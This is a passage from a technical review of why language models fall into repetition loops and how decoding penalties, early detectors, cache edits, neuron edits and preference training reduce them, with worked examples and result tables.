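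The penalty reduced loops to effectively zero in QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on AIME and GPQA questions, even with greedy decoding, without lowering accuracy. It slowed generation by 0.55% in a 1.5B model and by only 0.03% in a 32B model. With the best repetition penalty, up to about 4% of answers still looped at low temperatures.

Ginart and colleagues attribute this success partly to a penalty that grows quickly with the length of the repeat, but under their formula the penalty for extending a long repeat is at most 1 bit (0.15 logits) larger than for extending a one-token repeat. Nearly the whole penalty applies as soon as a token would extend any repeat, so the method probably works by preventing the first few copies. A loop that had already built up a lead of more than 2.7 logits would continue under greedy decoding despite the penalty. They found that a penalty strength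 of 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. They expect poorer results when a user asks for repetition. Their detector, which combines an AI judge with a search for exact repeats, may also miss semantic loops.

Contrastive search, a method from 2022, compares activations instead of words. For each likely candidate $v$ it computes

$$(1-\alpha)\, p(v) - \alpha \max_j \cos(h_v, h_j)$$

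where $h_v$ is the model's activation after writing $v$ and $h_j$ its activation at an earlier token, and it picks the candidate with the highest value. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a token with probability 0.9 and a similarity of 0.98 to an earlier position scores −0.23. A token with probability 0.05 and a similarity of 0.4 scores −0.22 and wins by a small margin. The approach suits loops, in which activations become nearly identical from cycle to cycle. But it needs an activation for every candidate, and it also penalises correct copies. Neither Chen and Wang nor Ginart and colleagues included it in their comparisons, so how it compares with newer penalties on long reasoning is unclear.

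### Detecting a loop early

A penalty applies to every answer, including the many that would never have looped. A detector can instead trigger a remedy only when a loop seems likely. Counting repeated phrases in the output detects a loop, but only after the model has written many copies. Reasoning models often repeat ideas before they repeat words, so their activations may give an earlier warning.

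Duan and colleagues built such a detector for statement loops. It averages the model's last-layer activations over each sentence and passes the average to a linear classifier, which returns a score $x_i$. Positive scores resemble looping text. One high score means little, so the detector adds up the scores with a method from industrial quality control called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

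The reference value $r$ is the average score in normal text. If $r$ is 0.2, a single sentence with a score of 0.9 raises the sum from 0 to 0.7, and a few ordinary sentences bring it back to 0. Five such high-scoring sentences in a row raise it from 0 to 3.5. The detector raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for three to five sentences, depending on the model.

Duan and colleagues tested the detector on eight models, using a balanced set of looping and normal outputs. It caught 64% to 76% of the loops before any verbatim repetition, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens in advance, but it also flagged 24% to 34% of the normal outputs. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to flag an output, the detector caught up to 86% of loops, but the false alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

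Half of the test outputs looped, far more than in ordinary use. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the detector caught 76% of loops early and raised false alarms on 28% of the outputs that didn't loop. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 answers looped, it would catch 38 of them early and raise 266 false alarms, so only one alarm in eight would be correct.

The threshold may also need better calibration. Duan and colleagues set it at least 20% above the highest sum observed on 50 normal examples per model. If new normal outputs resembled those 50, only about 2% should exceed the highest sum. The actual false alarm rate was more than ten times that, which suggests the calibration examples weren't representative.

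Xie and colleagues' detector uses only one activation per paragraph, taken at the line break that ends it. They collected 1,000 reasoning traces from each model, labelled everything after the first run of redundant paragraphs as repetitive, and trained a linear classifier to recognise repetitive paragraphs. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the classifier labelled 88% to 94% of paragraphs correctly in most tests, but only 78% on AIME problems at a temperature of 0.6. The detector adds at most about 0.4% to the running time.

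In one trace, the model correctly gave 10,007 as the sum of 6,270 and 3,737 but got 9,997 when it added the parts one by one, and it repeatedly returned to the mismatch. The classifier's score was close to zero when the contradiction first appeared and reached 1 after many restatements. The classifier therefore detects repetition already under way, whereas Duan and colleagues try to predict it.

### What to do after an alarm

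The simplest response to an alarm is to stop generating. This saves computation, but the model may not have stated its answer yet, and some alarms are false. Xie and colleagues compared three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers at a temperature of 0.6: the originals, answers cut off at the alarm, and answers the model continued after the cut.

| Test | Original | Cut off | Cut off and continued |
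|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.8% | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| MATH-500 | 90.8% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 29.2% | 37.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4% | 42.9% | 43.4% |

To continue an answer, the program removes the text from the alarm onward, adds "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem", and lets the model generate a few thousand more tokens. With greedy decoding, this shortened the 7B model's GPQA-Diamond answers by 54%, but accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At a temperature of 0.6, it shortened them by 14% with no loss of accuracy, since there was less repetition to remove.

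These results support cutting and continuing as a way to save tokens. Accuracy never rose more than 1.2 percentage points above the original, so the results don't show that the method helps a model solve many problems on which it was stuck. Xie and colleagues also report that some answers began to loop again after the restart. The restart removes the repeated text, but the reasoning that led up to the loop remains in the context.

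Duan and colleagues left the repeated text in place and added an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." When they added it after a sentence had repeated three times, the looping model ended its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 58% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Adding it at the early alarm raised this to 66% to 88%. All eight models improved, but only by 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to four of the 50 cases. For numerical loops, adding the instruction after 20 repetitions worked in 58% to 80% of cases.

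A model that has been repeating itself may only guess when its reasoning ends, and Duan and colleagues don't report accuracy for these cases. A guess is still more useful than an answer that never ends, but false alarms are harmful because they cut short reasoning that was going well.

A program can also go back to an earlier point and sample again. Pipis and colleagues' continuations of the problem about numbers divisible by 22 suggest that it should go back a long way. Both the student and its teacher did better when they continued from the first contradiction than from the start of the final loop, although the student still failed most of the time. This is only one problem, so the best distance to rewind is uncertain.

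Exploring several continuations at once avoids having to choose a restart point. *DTS* (2025) describes a method that grows a tree of possible continuations and favours the shorter ones that reach an answer. A looping branch doesn't finish, so the method uses a concise branch that does. This reduced the share of runs that hit the length limit for every model and dataset tested. The method works only if at least one branch escapes the loop, and the shortest finished answer may not be the best.

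Nobody has compared these responses on the same set of loops. A useful test would start each response from the same alarms, allow it the same number of additional tokens, and count correct answers as well as finished ones.

### Agents that repeat actions

An agent is a model that works on a task by using tools, such as a command line, over many turns. It can loop by issuing the same command repeatedly. Sampling penalties are a poor fix for this, because commands have fixed names and a good agent often has to run the same test several times.

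In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found an early warning sign of these loops. The entropy of each action, computed from the probabilities of its tokens, began to fall below the level of non-looping runs tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started.

Their detector uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the entropies of an agent's recent actions with those from runs that didn't loop. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent one is lower. With 20 values in each group there are 400 pairs, and the recent value should be lower in about 200 of them if nothing has changed. If it is lower in 340, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't require the entropies to follow any particular distribution. Low entropy alone doesn't prove that an agent is stuck, since the agent may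 be confident because the next step is obvious.

The two alternatives tested after an alarm were raising the temperature and replacing the agent's history with a summary. The table shows the share of runs that looped.

| Model | No intervention | Higher temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Raising the temperature prevented slightly more loops, but summarising the history preserved the success rate of strong models better. A summary can remove dozens of copies of a failed command while keeping the fact that it failed, whereas a higher temperature leaves the copies in place and makes every part of the next command more random, including file names. Most loops remained in both models, so repeated text in the history and low randomness are probably not the only causes. Claude Mythos Preview, for example,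 tried 847 times to get output from a broken tool. Neither method could have repaired the tool, but a summary that recorded the failures might have led the model to report the problem sooner.

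## Editing activations, caches and weights to stop loops

Penalties and restarts work on a model's output, but a program with access to the model's internals can intervene earlier. Researchers have stopped loops by damping part of the KV cache, deleting repeated text from it, and switching off selected neurons. Steering is a simpler edit that changes only the activations, but it can cause loops itself.

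### When steering causes repetition

Steering usually adds the same vector to one layer's activations at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the chosen direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Subtracting a model's average activation over repetitive text from its average over varied text can give a direction that reduces repetition. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes this approach for models that write protein sequences.

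If $\alpha$ is too large, steering can make a model repeat itself even when the direction has nothing to do with repetition. In 2024, Anthropic steered a version of Claude to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to get a similar result from Llama 3.1 8B by steering with an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower. Weak steering had no visible effect, and strong steering produced "E E E E E". The best strength was about half the typical length of that layer's activation vectors, but the usable range was narrow and depended on the prompt. When Louapre asked the model who it was, it described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When he asked for business ideas, the answer hardly changed at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

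A two-token example shows why the range is narrow. Suppose each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the logit of one token, which starts 5 logits behind its rival on one prompt and 7 behind on another:

| Strength | Probability, starting 5 behind | Probability, starting 7 behind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27% | 5% |
| 11 | 62% | 18% |
| 14 | 88% | 50% |

The steering doesn't weaken after the model writes the token, so the next prediction gets the same push. In the formula $g = b + rn$, steering raises the standing bias $b$, and each repeat then adds $r$. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar pattern, in which unrelated tokens begin to lose probability as the strength grows, while tokens for the target concept are still gaining it.

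Strong steering can also push activations outside the model's normal range. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for repetitive or incoherent text, and they tested whether steering fewer tokens would help. In Gemma-2 2B, repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered, even with a repetition penalty and a limit on activation size. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language.

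Other researchers vary the steering strength instead. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that steering at a constant strength can produce loops such as "Since Since Since..." and proposes reducing the strength as the answer gets longer. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) describes searching for a suitable strength for each input, because a fixed strength is too weak for some inputs and produces degenerate text for others.

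Steering may also fail to rescue text that has already gone wrong. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) found that constant steering with a direction for degenerate text made no detectable difference to whether a model recovered. This is only indirect evidence about loops, because most of the degenerate passages drifted from the story, became incoherent or started to sound like a chatbot.

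### Damping persistent directions in the cache

Reinforced Mode Regulation (RMR), developed by Du and Tanaka-Ishii, edits the values in the KV cache but not the keys. Changing the keys would shift attention and could disrupt the model's access to the whole context.

RMR weakens the directions in which the values persist most from one token to the next. For each attention head, the program does the following:

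1. It keeps running estimates of two matrices. $\Sigma$ describes how much the value vectors vary in each direction, and $\Sigma_\Delta$ describes how closely each vector's variation matches the next one's.
2. It finds the directions $u$ and numbers $\lambda$ that satisfy
$$\Sigma_\Delta u = \lambda \Sigma u$$
This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Including $\Sigma$ on the right prevents a direction from scoring highly just because the values vary a lot along it.
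3. It estimates the eight highest values of $\lambda$ and selects the directions where $\lambda$ exceeds 0.8.
4. It shrinks the stored values along those directions, then repeats the process every ten tokens or so.

The number $\lambda$ is the correlation between a value's component along $u$ and the same component at the next token. Suppose the component switches between +1 and −1 every ten tokens. Out of every ten products of neighbouring components, nine are +1 and one is −1, so $\lambda$ is 0.8, which is exactly the threshold. RMR damps a component that switches every 50 tokens ($\lambda = 0.96$) but not one that switches every three ($\lambda = 0.33$).

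The damping step is

$$V \leftarrow V - \eta\,\Gamma V U U^\top$$

where $V$ holds the stored values and $U$ the selected directions. The strength $\eta$ is 0.7, and $\Gamma$ reduces it by 0.5% for each token of age. A component of 10 in the latest token therefore shrinks to about 3, while the same component 500 tokens earlier shrinks only to about 9.4. Repeated damping weakens it further if the direction stays above the threshold.

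The table shows the share of runs in which Qwen3-4B-Base continued the Heidegger article without collapsing. As before, a run counts as collapsed if its correlation dimension fell to 8 or below.

| Setting | Length | Standard | RMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 1,000 tokens | 8% | 56% |
| Entropy held at 1 nat | 1,000 tokens | 5% | 33% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 4,000 tokens | 6% | 99% |

At 4,000 tokens, raising the temperature to 1.2 without RMR prevented collapse in only 55% of runs. RMR also kept the dimension higher in most continuations of 60 encyclopedia articles, and in two instruction-tuned models.

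To check text quality, Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model rate runs that hadn't collapsed. Neither model's ratings differed significantly between RMR and standard generation. But GPT-5-mini gave both kinds of 4,000-token text less than 3 out of 10 for introducing new information, so text that avoided collapse could still add little that was new. DeepSeek's average ratings were higher, between 5 and 7. The rated texts were generated at temperatures of 1.0 and above, so the quality of the runs that RMR kept from collapsing at 0.7 is unknown.

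RMR weakens the most persistent direction in most layers even when the model isn't looping, because that direction's $\lambda$ is close to 1 in ordinary text too. Some of what persists may be useful, such as an instruction the model has to follow throughout an answer. Du and Tanaka-Ishii expect topic and style to survive because these depend on moderately persistent directions, but they haven't tested RMR on code, reasoning or conversations.

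### Deleting the repeated text from the cache

LoopGuard, a method by Xu, Wu and colleagues, removes much of a loop from the cache after the loop has formed. The user still sees the repeated text, but the model can no longer attend to the removed tokens.

The program monitors the last 256 tokens for three warning signs:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- A standard compression program can shrink the text to less than 12% of its size.
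- The model's top choice has had a probability above 0.9 for several steps in a row.

The program must find at least two signs, plus either a repeating tail or almost no new content for several steps. This reduces false alarms from briefly predictable text, such as the punctuation in structured data. A loop that repeats a long paragraph might not show the first sign, because 256 tokens of it could include more than 51 distinct ones.

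After an alarm, the program keeps the first 32 tokens of the prompt, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and a sample of the recent text without the repeated part. If the loop soon returns, the program keeps even less of the recent text. It then waits at least 32 steps before intervening again.

Xu, Wu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on the same two sets of prompts as the cache policies. For the 300 structured-data prompts, the model has to list the people, places and organisations in a long transcript. For the other 200, it has to keep revising its interpretation of a story. The table shows how often the models looped with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens.

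| Task and model | Full cache | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Structured lists, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 1.3% |
| Structured lists, Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 1.7% |
| Repeated revision, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| Repeated revision, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 2.3% |

These rates overstate how completely LoopGuard prevents loops. An output counted as looping only if it was repetitive overall and ran to at least 2,480 tokens, so one that looped for a while and then stopped would count as a success. LoopGuard typically intervened three to five times per output, which suggests the models often began to loop again. The scoring also used the same thresholds for distinct tokens and compression as the alarm. Still, the text became much more varied with LoopGuard. Around half of the tokens in its outputs were distinct, compared with about a tenth with a full cache.

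The timing of the deletions mattered. Pruning the cache without waiting for the alarm left 79.8% of outputs looping, despite an average of 12.5 interventions. Relying only on the model's confidence left 35.4% looping.

It is less clear whether the guarded models did their tasks. Their outputs averaged about 1,300 to 1,450 tokens, and Xu, Wu and colleagues say they ended naturally. But the revision prompts told the models to keep repeating the cycle, so stopping could mean that a model had lost its instructions. The prompts averaged 3,853 tokens in one set and 5,376 in the other, and LoopGuard kept at most 1,024 tokens in total, so an intervention had to discard about three quarters or more of a typical prompt. Xu, Wu and colleagues didn't report whether the extracted lists were correct.

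Losing the prompt can't be the whole explanation. StreamingLLM had the same cache limit and looped in at least 97% of outputs. Unlike LoopGuard, it keeps the latest tokens even when they are copies, so removing the copies probably mattered. A stricter test would instead delete the same number of other tokens at the same moments.

Xu, Wu and colleagues tested LoopGuard's accuracy on questions that require combining facts from several passages. LoopGuard scored 53.6 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for the full cache and 33.7 for H2O, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention. These scores don't show much about how LoopGuard affects long outputs, because the answers to such questions are usually short and LoopGuard can't intervene in the first 64 steps.

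### Finding neurons to edit

A weight edit changes the model permanently, so no extra program is needed while the model runs. Lazaridis and colleagues edited the weights of four Gemma 4 models. They ran eight prompts asking for factual lists on each model, using eight random seeds per prompt, both with and without chain of thought, for 128 outputs per model.

They began with a recorded run that looped. One layer at a time, they set the output of either the attention heads or the feed-forward network to zero and measured how much the probability of the next token in the loop changed. This suggested which layers to examine. They then scored every neuron $n$ in a promising layer:

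$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\text{loop token})}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

Here $a_n(p)$ is the neuron's activity at position $p$, and the derivative is the rate at which the loop token's log-probability changes with that activity. Their product estimates the neuron's contribution to the log-probability. If a neuron has an activity of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 at one position, its score there is −0.6. Setting the activity to zero should then multiply the token's probability by about $e^{-0.6}$, or 0.55. Neurons with negative scores promote the loop, and those with positive scores oppose it. The method is fast because it scores all the neurons at once with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

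Finally, the researchers zeroed, weakened, amplified or inverted the highest-ranked neurons and generated complete answers to see whether loops became rarer. Inverting a neuron reverses its effect on the residual stream, so a neuron that promoted the loop now opposes it.

The 26B model needed a different approach because much of its feed-forward computation takes place in small networks called experts. Each layer has 128 experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In one recorded loop, the router's use of three experts rose from under 6% of tokens before the loop to over 60% during it. Lazaridis and colleagues switched those three off.

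### Results on new runs

The researchers chose edits that worked on the original prompts and seeds, so the loop counts on those prompts and seeds are weak evidence of how the edits would perform in future use. They therefore tested the final edits with new seeds on six other prompts. Four of these rephrased the original requests, and two asked for new lists, the US states and the chemical elements. They also made five random edits per model, each matching the chosen edit in layer, type and number of components.

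| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 original runs | Loops in 96 new runs | Loops in new runs with random edits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron inverted, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | Three neurons zeroed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | Three experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |

Across the four models, loops in the new runs fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the chosen edit did far better than any random one. In the 31B model, random edits removed about four of the 13 loops on average, so some of the benefit may come from almost any disturbance to the network. In the 26B model, the random edits did as well as the chosen one, so there is no good evidence that those three experts are special.

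All the loops in the new runs came from the four rephrased prompts. No model looped on the states or the elements even before the edits, so we can't tell from those prompts whether the edits prevent loops on new subjects. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for the small number of prompts, the overall reduction in loops remained statistically significant, but the reductions in individual models did not.

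The simplest edit, inverting a single neuron, did worst on new runs. It had eliminated all 13 of E2B's loops in the original runs, but in the new ones it removed five of the six loops and introduced three others. It may have worked so well at first partly because the researchers had tried many edits and kept the best.

### Rankings that change from run to run

If a fixed set of neurons caused these loops, different looping runs should produce similar neuron rankings. Lazaridis and colleagues compared six runs each from E4B and 31B and found little agreement. The rank correlation between runs of the same prompt averaged 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. About 10% of the top 100 neurons matched in E4B and 20% in 31B. This overlap is well above chance, since a layer in E4B has about 10,000 neurons, but too low to identify a fixed group.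 The layer with the strongest effect also never matched the layer they had edited.

This may be because the neurons that matter depend partly on which answer the model is stuck on, in which case a new subject might need a new edit. The evidence comes from the search in the 31B model, whose loops often settled on "The Message" when it listed episodes of *Firefly* and on "The Detail" for *The Wire*. Zeroing only neurons that ranked highly for both prompts barely helped, leaving 9 to 11 loops in 64 runs with chain of thought, compared with 13 before. Zeroing the top 1,000 neurons for *Firefly* together with the top 100 for *The Wire* removed all 13.

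### Where a loop is visible and where editing works

In E2B, the layers that wrote the repeated word were not the best ones to edit. During one loop on the constellation list, the model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the feed-forward output of layer 13 cut this to 0.017, and zeroing that of layer 15 cut it to 0.002. But when Lazaridis and colleagues edited neurons at layer 15, the model started repeating a different constellation.

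The neuron they inverted is in layer 10. Zeroing it at the point of the loop changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001, so the single-token test would have missed it. They found it by trying edits in layers 8 to 20 and counting loops in complete answers. They suggest that the neuron makes the repeated word slightly more likely at each of hundreds of tokens, which gradually leads the answer into the loop.

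Zeroing the three strongest loop-promoting neurons in layer 10 didn't fully stop E2B from looping. It still looped in 4 of 128 runs, on different constellations, perhaps because other neurons took over. Another possible reason is that zeroing a neuron only removes one source of support for the loop, while inverting it actively opposes the loop. Both explanations are plausible, but the single inverted neuron worked poorly on new runs, which makes them less certain.

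### What the weight edits cost

The edited models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. On the three tests not used to choose the edits, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 4. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the margins of error were about 3.5 to 6 points, so the results don't rule out a modest loss.

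The edit's drawbacks are clearer on the list tasks. With chain of thought on, E2B finished 33 of its 48 new runs after the edit, compared with 44 before, and gave about 13 fewer distinct items per answer. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the original 31B model wrote a complete list of constellations in five of eight runs, and the edited model did so in one. In the other seven, the edited model skipped its usual final check of the alphabet and kept correcting itself endlessly. In both larger models, doom looping replaced many of the tight loops at such limits.

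Editing the 26B model more aggressively made things worse. Zeroing 100 neurons in the part of the network that processes every token lowered its score on grade-school math by 34 points. Switching off the experts most active during long self-correction caused new loops in five of eight runs on the list of Pokémon. Those experts probably also help with ordinary reasoning.

A similar edit to Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another family, inverted 100 neurons and reduced looping outputs from 74 to 42 out of 400. However, 24 of those 42 were on prompts that hadn't caused a loop before the edit. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better continuations, removed every detected loop on the same prompts.

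### Choosing between the methods

The three methods differ in what information about a loop they require beforehand and in how well researchers have tested them against random edits.

| | RMR | LoopGuard | Weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Throughout the text | After an alarm | Throughout the text |
| Needs | Access to the cache | Access to the cache | Recorded loops and a search for each model |
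| Tested on | Encyclopedia articles, three models | Prompts that force loops, two small models | Mainly factual lists, six models |
| Main cost or risk | Effect on code and reasoning unknown | Loses most of a long prompt | Unfinished lists, new loops |
| Compared with random edits | Much better | Not tested | Better in some models, no better in 26B |

RMR looks the most general because it finds the directions to damp as the model writes, without needing examples of earlier loops. Its comparison with random directions is also good causal evidence that persistent directions help to sustain collapse. Weight edits provide comparably strong evidence only in E4B and in the 31B model with chain of thought. LoopGuard had the largest effect, but it changes so much of the context at once that it is harder to tell from its results what sustained the loop.

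A weight edit like the one in E4B is attractive for a short list task on which one model often loops, because it adds no computation. LoopGuard's selective timing is better suited to long outputs that usually go well, provided the program protects the whole instruction and not just its first 32 tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest combining the two by applying an edit only while a detector reports a loop. This could preserve the alphabet check that the permanent edit removed from the 31B model.

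## Training models to loop less

Training can adjust all of a model's weights, using examples of what the model should and shouldn't write, while a weight edit changes a few components that researchers have picked out. In the formula $g = b + rn$, training can lower $b$, which makes the first repeat less likely, or $r$, which makes a loop easier to leave. If a model repeats itself because it can't find the next step, neither change helps much, and training has to correct the learning error behind the loop.

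### Penalising reused words

Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token and doesn't distinguish between the wrong ones. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a term that lowers the probability of tokens already in the context:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - p(c)\right)$$

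Here $x_t$ is the correct token, $C_t$ contains every other token that has already appeared, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha = 1$, a token in $C_t$ with probability 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 2.3.

The trouble is that people reuse words constantly. In the Wikipedia articles that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of words had already occurred in the previous 128. The penalty spares a used word where it is the correct one, but applies everywhere else. Suppose that in some context, a name from earlier in the text comes next 60% of the time and a new word comes next 40% of the time. Ordinary training would give the name a probability of 0.6. With the penalty at $\alpha = 1$, the probability $q$ that minimises the average loss satisfies

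$$\frac{0.6}{q} = \frac{0.4 + 0.4}{1-q}, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx 0.43$$

Greedy decoding would now choose the new word, although the name is right more often.

The penalty can also promote irrelevant words. If a previously used token has a probability of 0.8, the logit of an unrelated token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of +0.03, compared with −0.01 in ordinary training. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) notes that the model may then start repeating such tokens.

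Welleck and colleagues also devised a more selective version. The model writes a 100-word continuation of a 50-word passage, and the loss penalises only the words in it that belong to a repeated sequence, so the model trains on its own mistakes. This training took only 1,500 updates and, in GPT-2, cut the share of repeated four-token sequences from 50.6% to 4.2%.

Both versions make repetition less likely, but they don't stop it from reinforcing itself. When Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence in the input to a model trained with unlikelihood, the probabilities the model gave the sentence's tokens still rose with almost every copy.

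### Teaching a model to leave a loop

Xu and colleagues designed DITTO to reverse that rise. They take a sentence from the training text and repeat it until it fills the model's context. For the $l$-th token of the $n$-th repeat, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{n,l} = -\log\left(1 - \left|\,p_{n,l} - \lambda\, p^{*}_{n-1,l}\right|\right)$$

where $p_{n,l}$ is the token's probability in this copy and $p^{*}_{n-1,l}$ its probability in the previous one. The asterisk means that training treats the earlier probability as a fixed number. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by raising the earlier probability instead of lowering the later one.

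The loss is zero when each probability is $\lambda$ times the previous one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token that starts with probability 0.8 should fall to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over the next three copies. If the model gives the first repeat 0.9 instead of 0.4, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If it gives 0.1, the loss is 0.36, so the model also learns not to lower the probability too quickly.

Halving each token's probability cuts the probability of a whole sentence by much more than half. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.8, the model writes the sentence with probability 0.11. If each token's probability is halved to 0.4, the probability of a second copy is about 0.0001. For small probabilities, each halving lowers the logit by about 0.7, so DITTO in effect makes $r$ negative.

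Half of the training updates used repeated sentences and the other half used ordinary text, which Xu and colleagues argue preserves useful repetition, such as names and set phrases. They compared DITTO with unlikelihood training on Wikipedia articles, using greedy decoding. MAUVE measures how closely a model's texts resemble human-written ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
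|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, all used words | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, both versions | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

The two versions of unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but Xu and colleagues report that their continuations usually had little to do with the opening passage. Human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons with text from unlikelihood training. DITTO is also the only method in the table that improved perplexity, which suggests that it did little harm to useful copying.

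In the repeated-sentence test, the DITTO model's token probabilities dropped quickly with each copy of the sentence. This test closely resembles the training data, so the lower rate of repeated sentences in the model's own writing is better evidence that the method works, but plenty of shorter repetition remained. DITTO also made less difference with top-p sampling, where the share of repeated four-word sequences fell only from 1.4% to 1.0%.

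DITTO comes closest to teaching a model to leave a loop, because it trains the model to be less likely to repeat a sentence the more times it has already appeared. Its training examples repeat sentences verbatim, so they may not help with semantic loops. The loss also makes no exception for repetition that a user has requested, so a trained model might stop too early when asked to write a sentence eight times.

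### Correcting the token that starts the loop

Most recent methods train on loops that the model itself has produced. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) describes doing this with a small reasoning model. For each prompt, the model wrote five sampled answers and one greedy answer. Another model picked the best of the six, and preference training made that answer more likely than a rejected one. If any of the six looped, it became the rejected answer, however good it was otherwise. This reduced the share of looping answers from 15.0% to 4.3%.

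A whole answer may contain thousands of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the loop. In July 2026, Liquid AI published Antidoom, a method that trains on only one token per example:

1. The model answers hard mathematics and coding prompts at a low temperature.
2. A detector looks for a passage that occurs at least four times in a row and covers at least 60 characters.
3. The program finds the first token of the first repeat and marks it as rejected.
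4. From the model's other likely choices at that point, the program keeps up to 20 as preferred tokens.

In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common rejected token was "the", which began 11% of loops. "So" began 5%, and "Alternatively" and "Wait" about 3% each. These words are useful elsewhere, so the program limits how often each one appears in the training set. Otherwise the model might learn to avoid them, which would damage its reasoning.

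The training algorithm, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), comes from *Antislop*, a project to rid models of overused phrases. FTPO raises the logits of the preferred tokens relative to the rejected one. It lets these logits move fairly freely but keeps the logits of all other tokens close to their original values. It compares logits rather than probabilities because, under softmax, changing one token's probability affects every other token's.

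Looping in LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 10.2% to 1.4%, and in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding it fell from 22.9% to 1%. Both models also scored higher on benchmarks. Liquid AI attributes the gain entirely to reduced looping, because the training examples contain no new mathematics or code. After training, the models did best at low temperatures and worse near 1. High temperatures may therefore have helped these models mainly by preventing loops, which fits Pipis and colleagues' description of temperature as a stopgap.

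Antidoom lowers the chance of the first repeat at places where loops have begun before. It doesn't supply the step the model was missing or train the model to leave a loop that has already formed. Liquid AI found that new loops could appear elsewhere after the first round of training, and recommends further rounds to deal with them.

### Preference training against neuron edits

Lazaridis and colleagues compared FTPO with their edit of 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained on 20,000 preference pairs and tested each version on the same 400 new prompts. One FTPO version stopped training early, as Liquid AI recommends, and the other went through all the examples once. The last column gives accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

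| Version | Loops, Liquid AI's detector | Loops, Lazaridis and colleagues' detector | Finished normally | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 74 | 95 | 88.2% |
| 100 neurons inverted | 104 | 42 | 166 | 95.2% |
| FTPO, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 189 | 89.8% |
| FTPO, all examples | 26 | 23 | – | 15.4% |

FTPO's advantage is large in loop counts but much smaller in finished answers. Of the 181 outputs that had originally looped, 113 still ran to the length limit after early-stopped training. Some of these might have finished with a higher limit, while others may have been endless corrections with no repeated phrase. Either way, a loop rate of zero overstates how many problems FTPO solved.

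This training can easily go too far. Liquid AI typically stops when the preferred tokens have overtaken the rejected one in just 35% of the examples. In the last row, training continued through the whole set, which brought some loops back and sharply lowered six of the seven benchmark scores.

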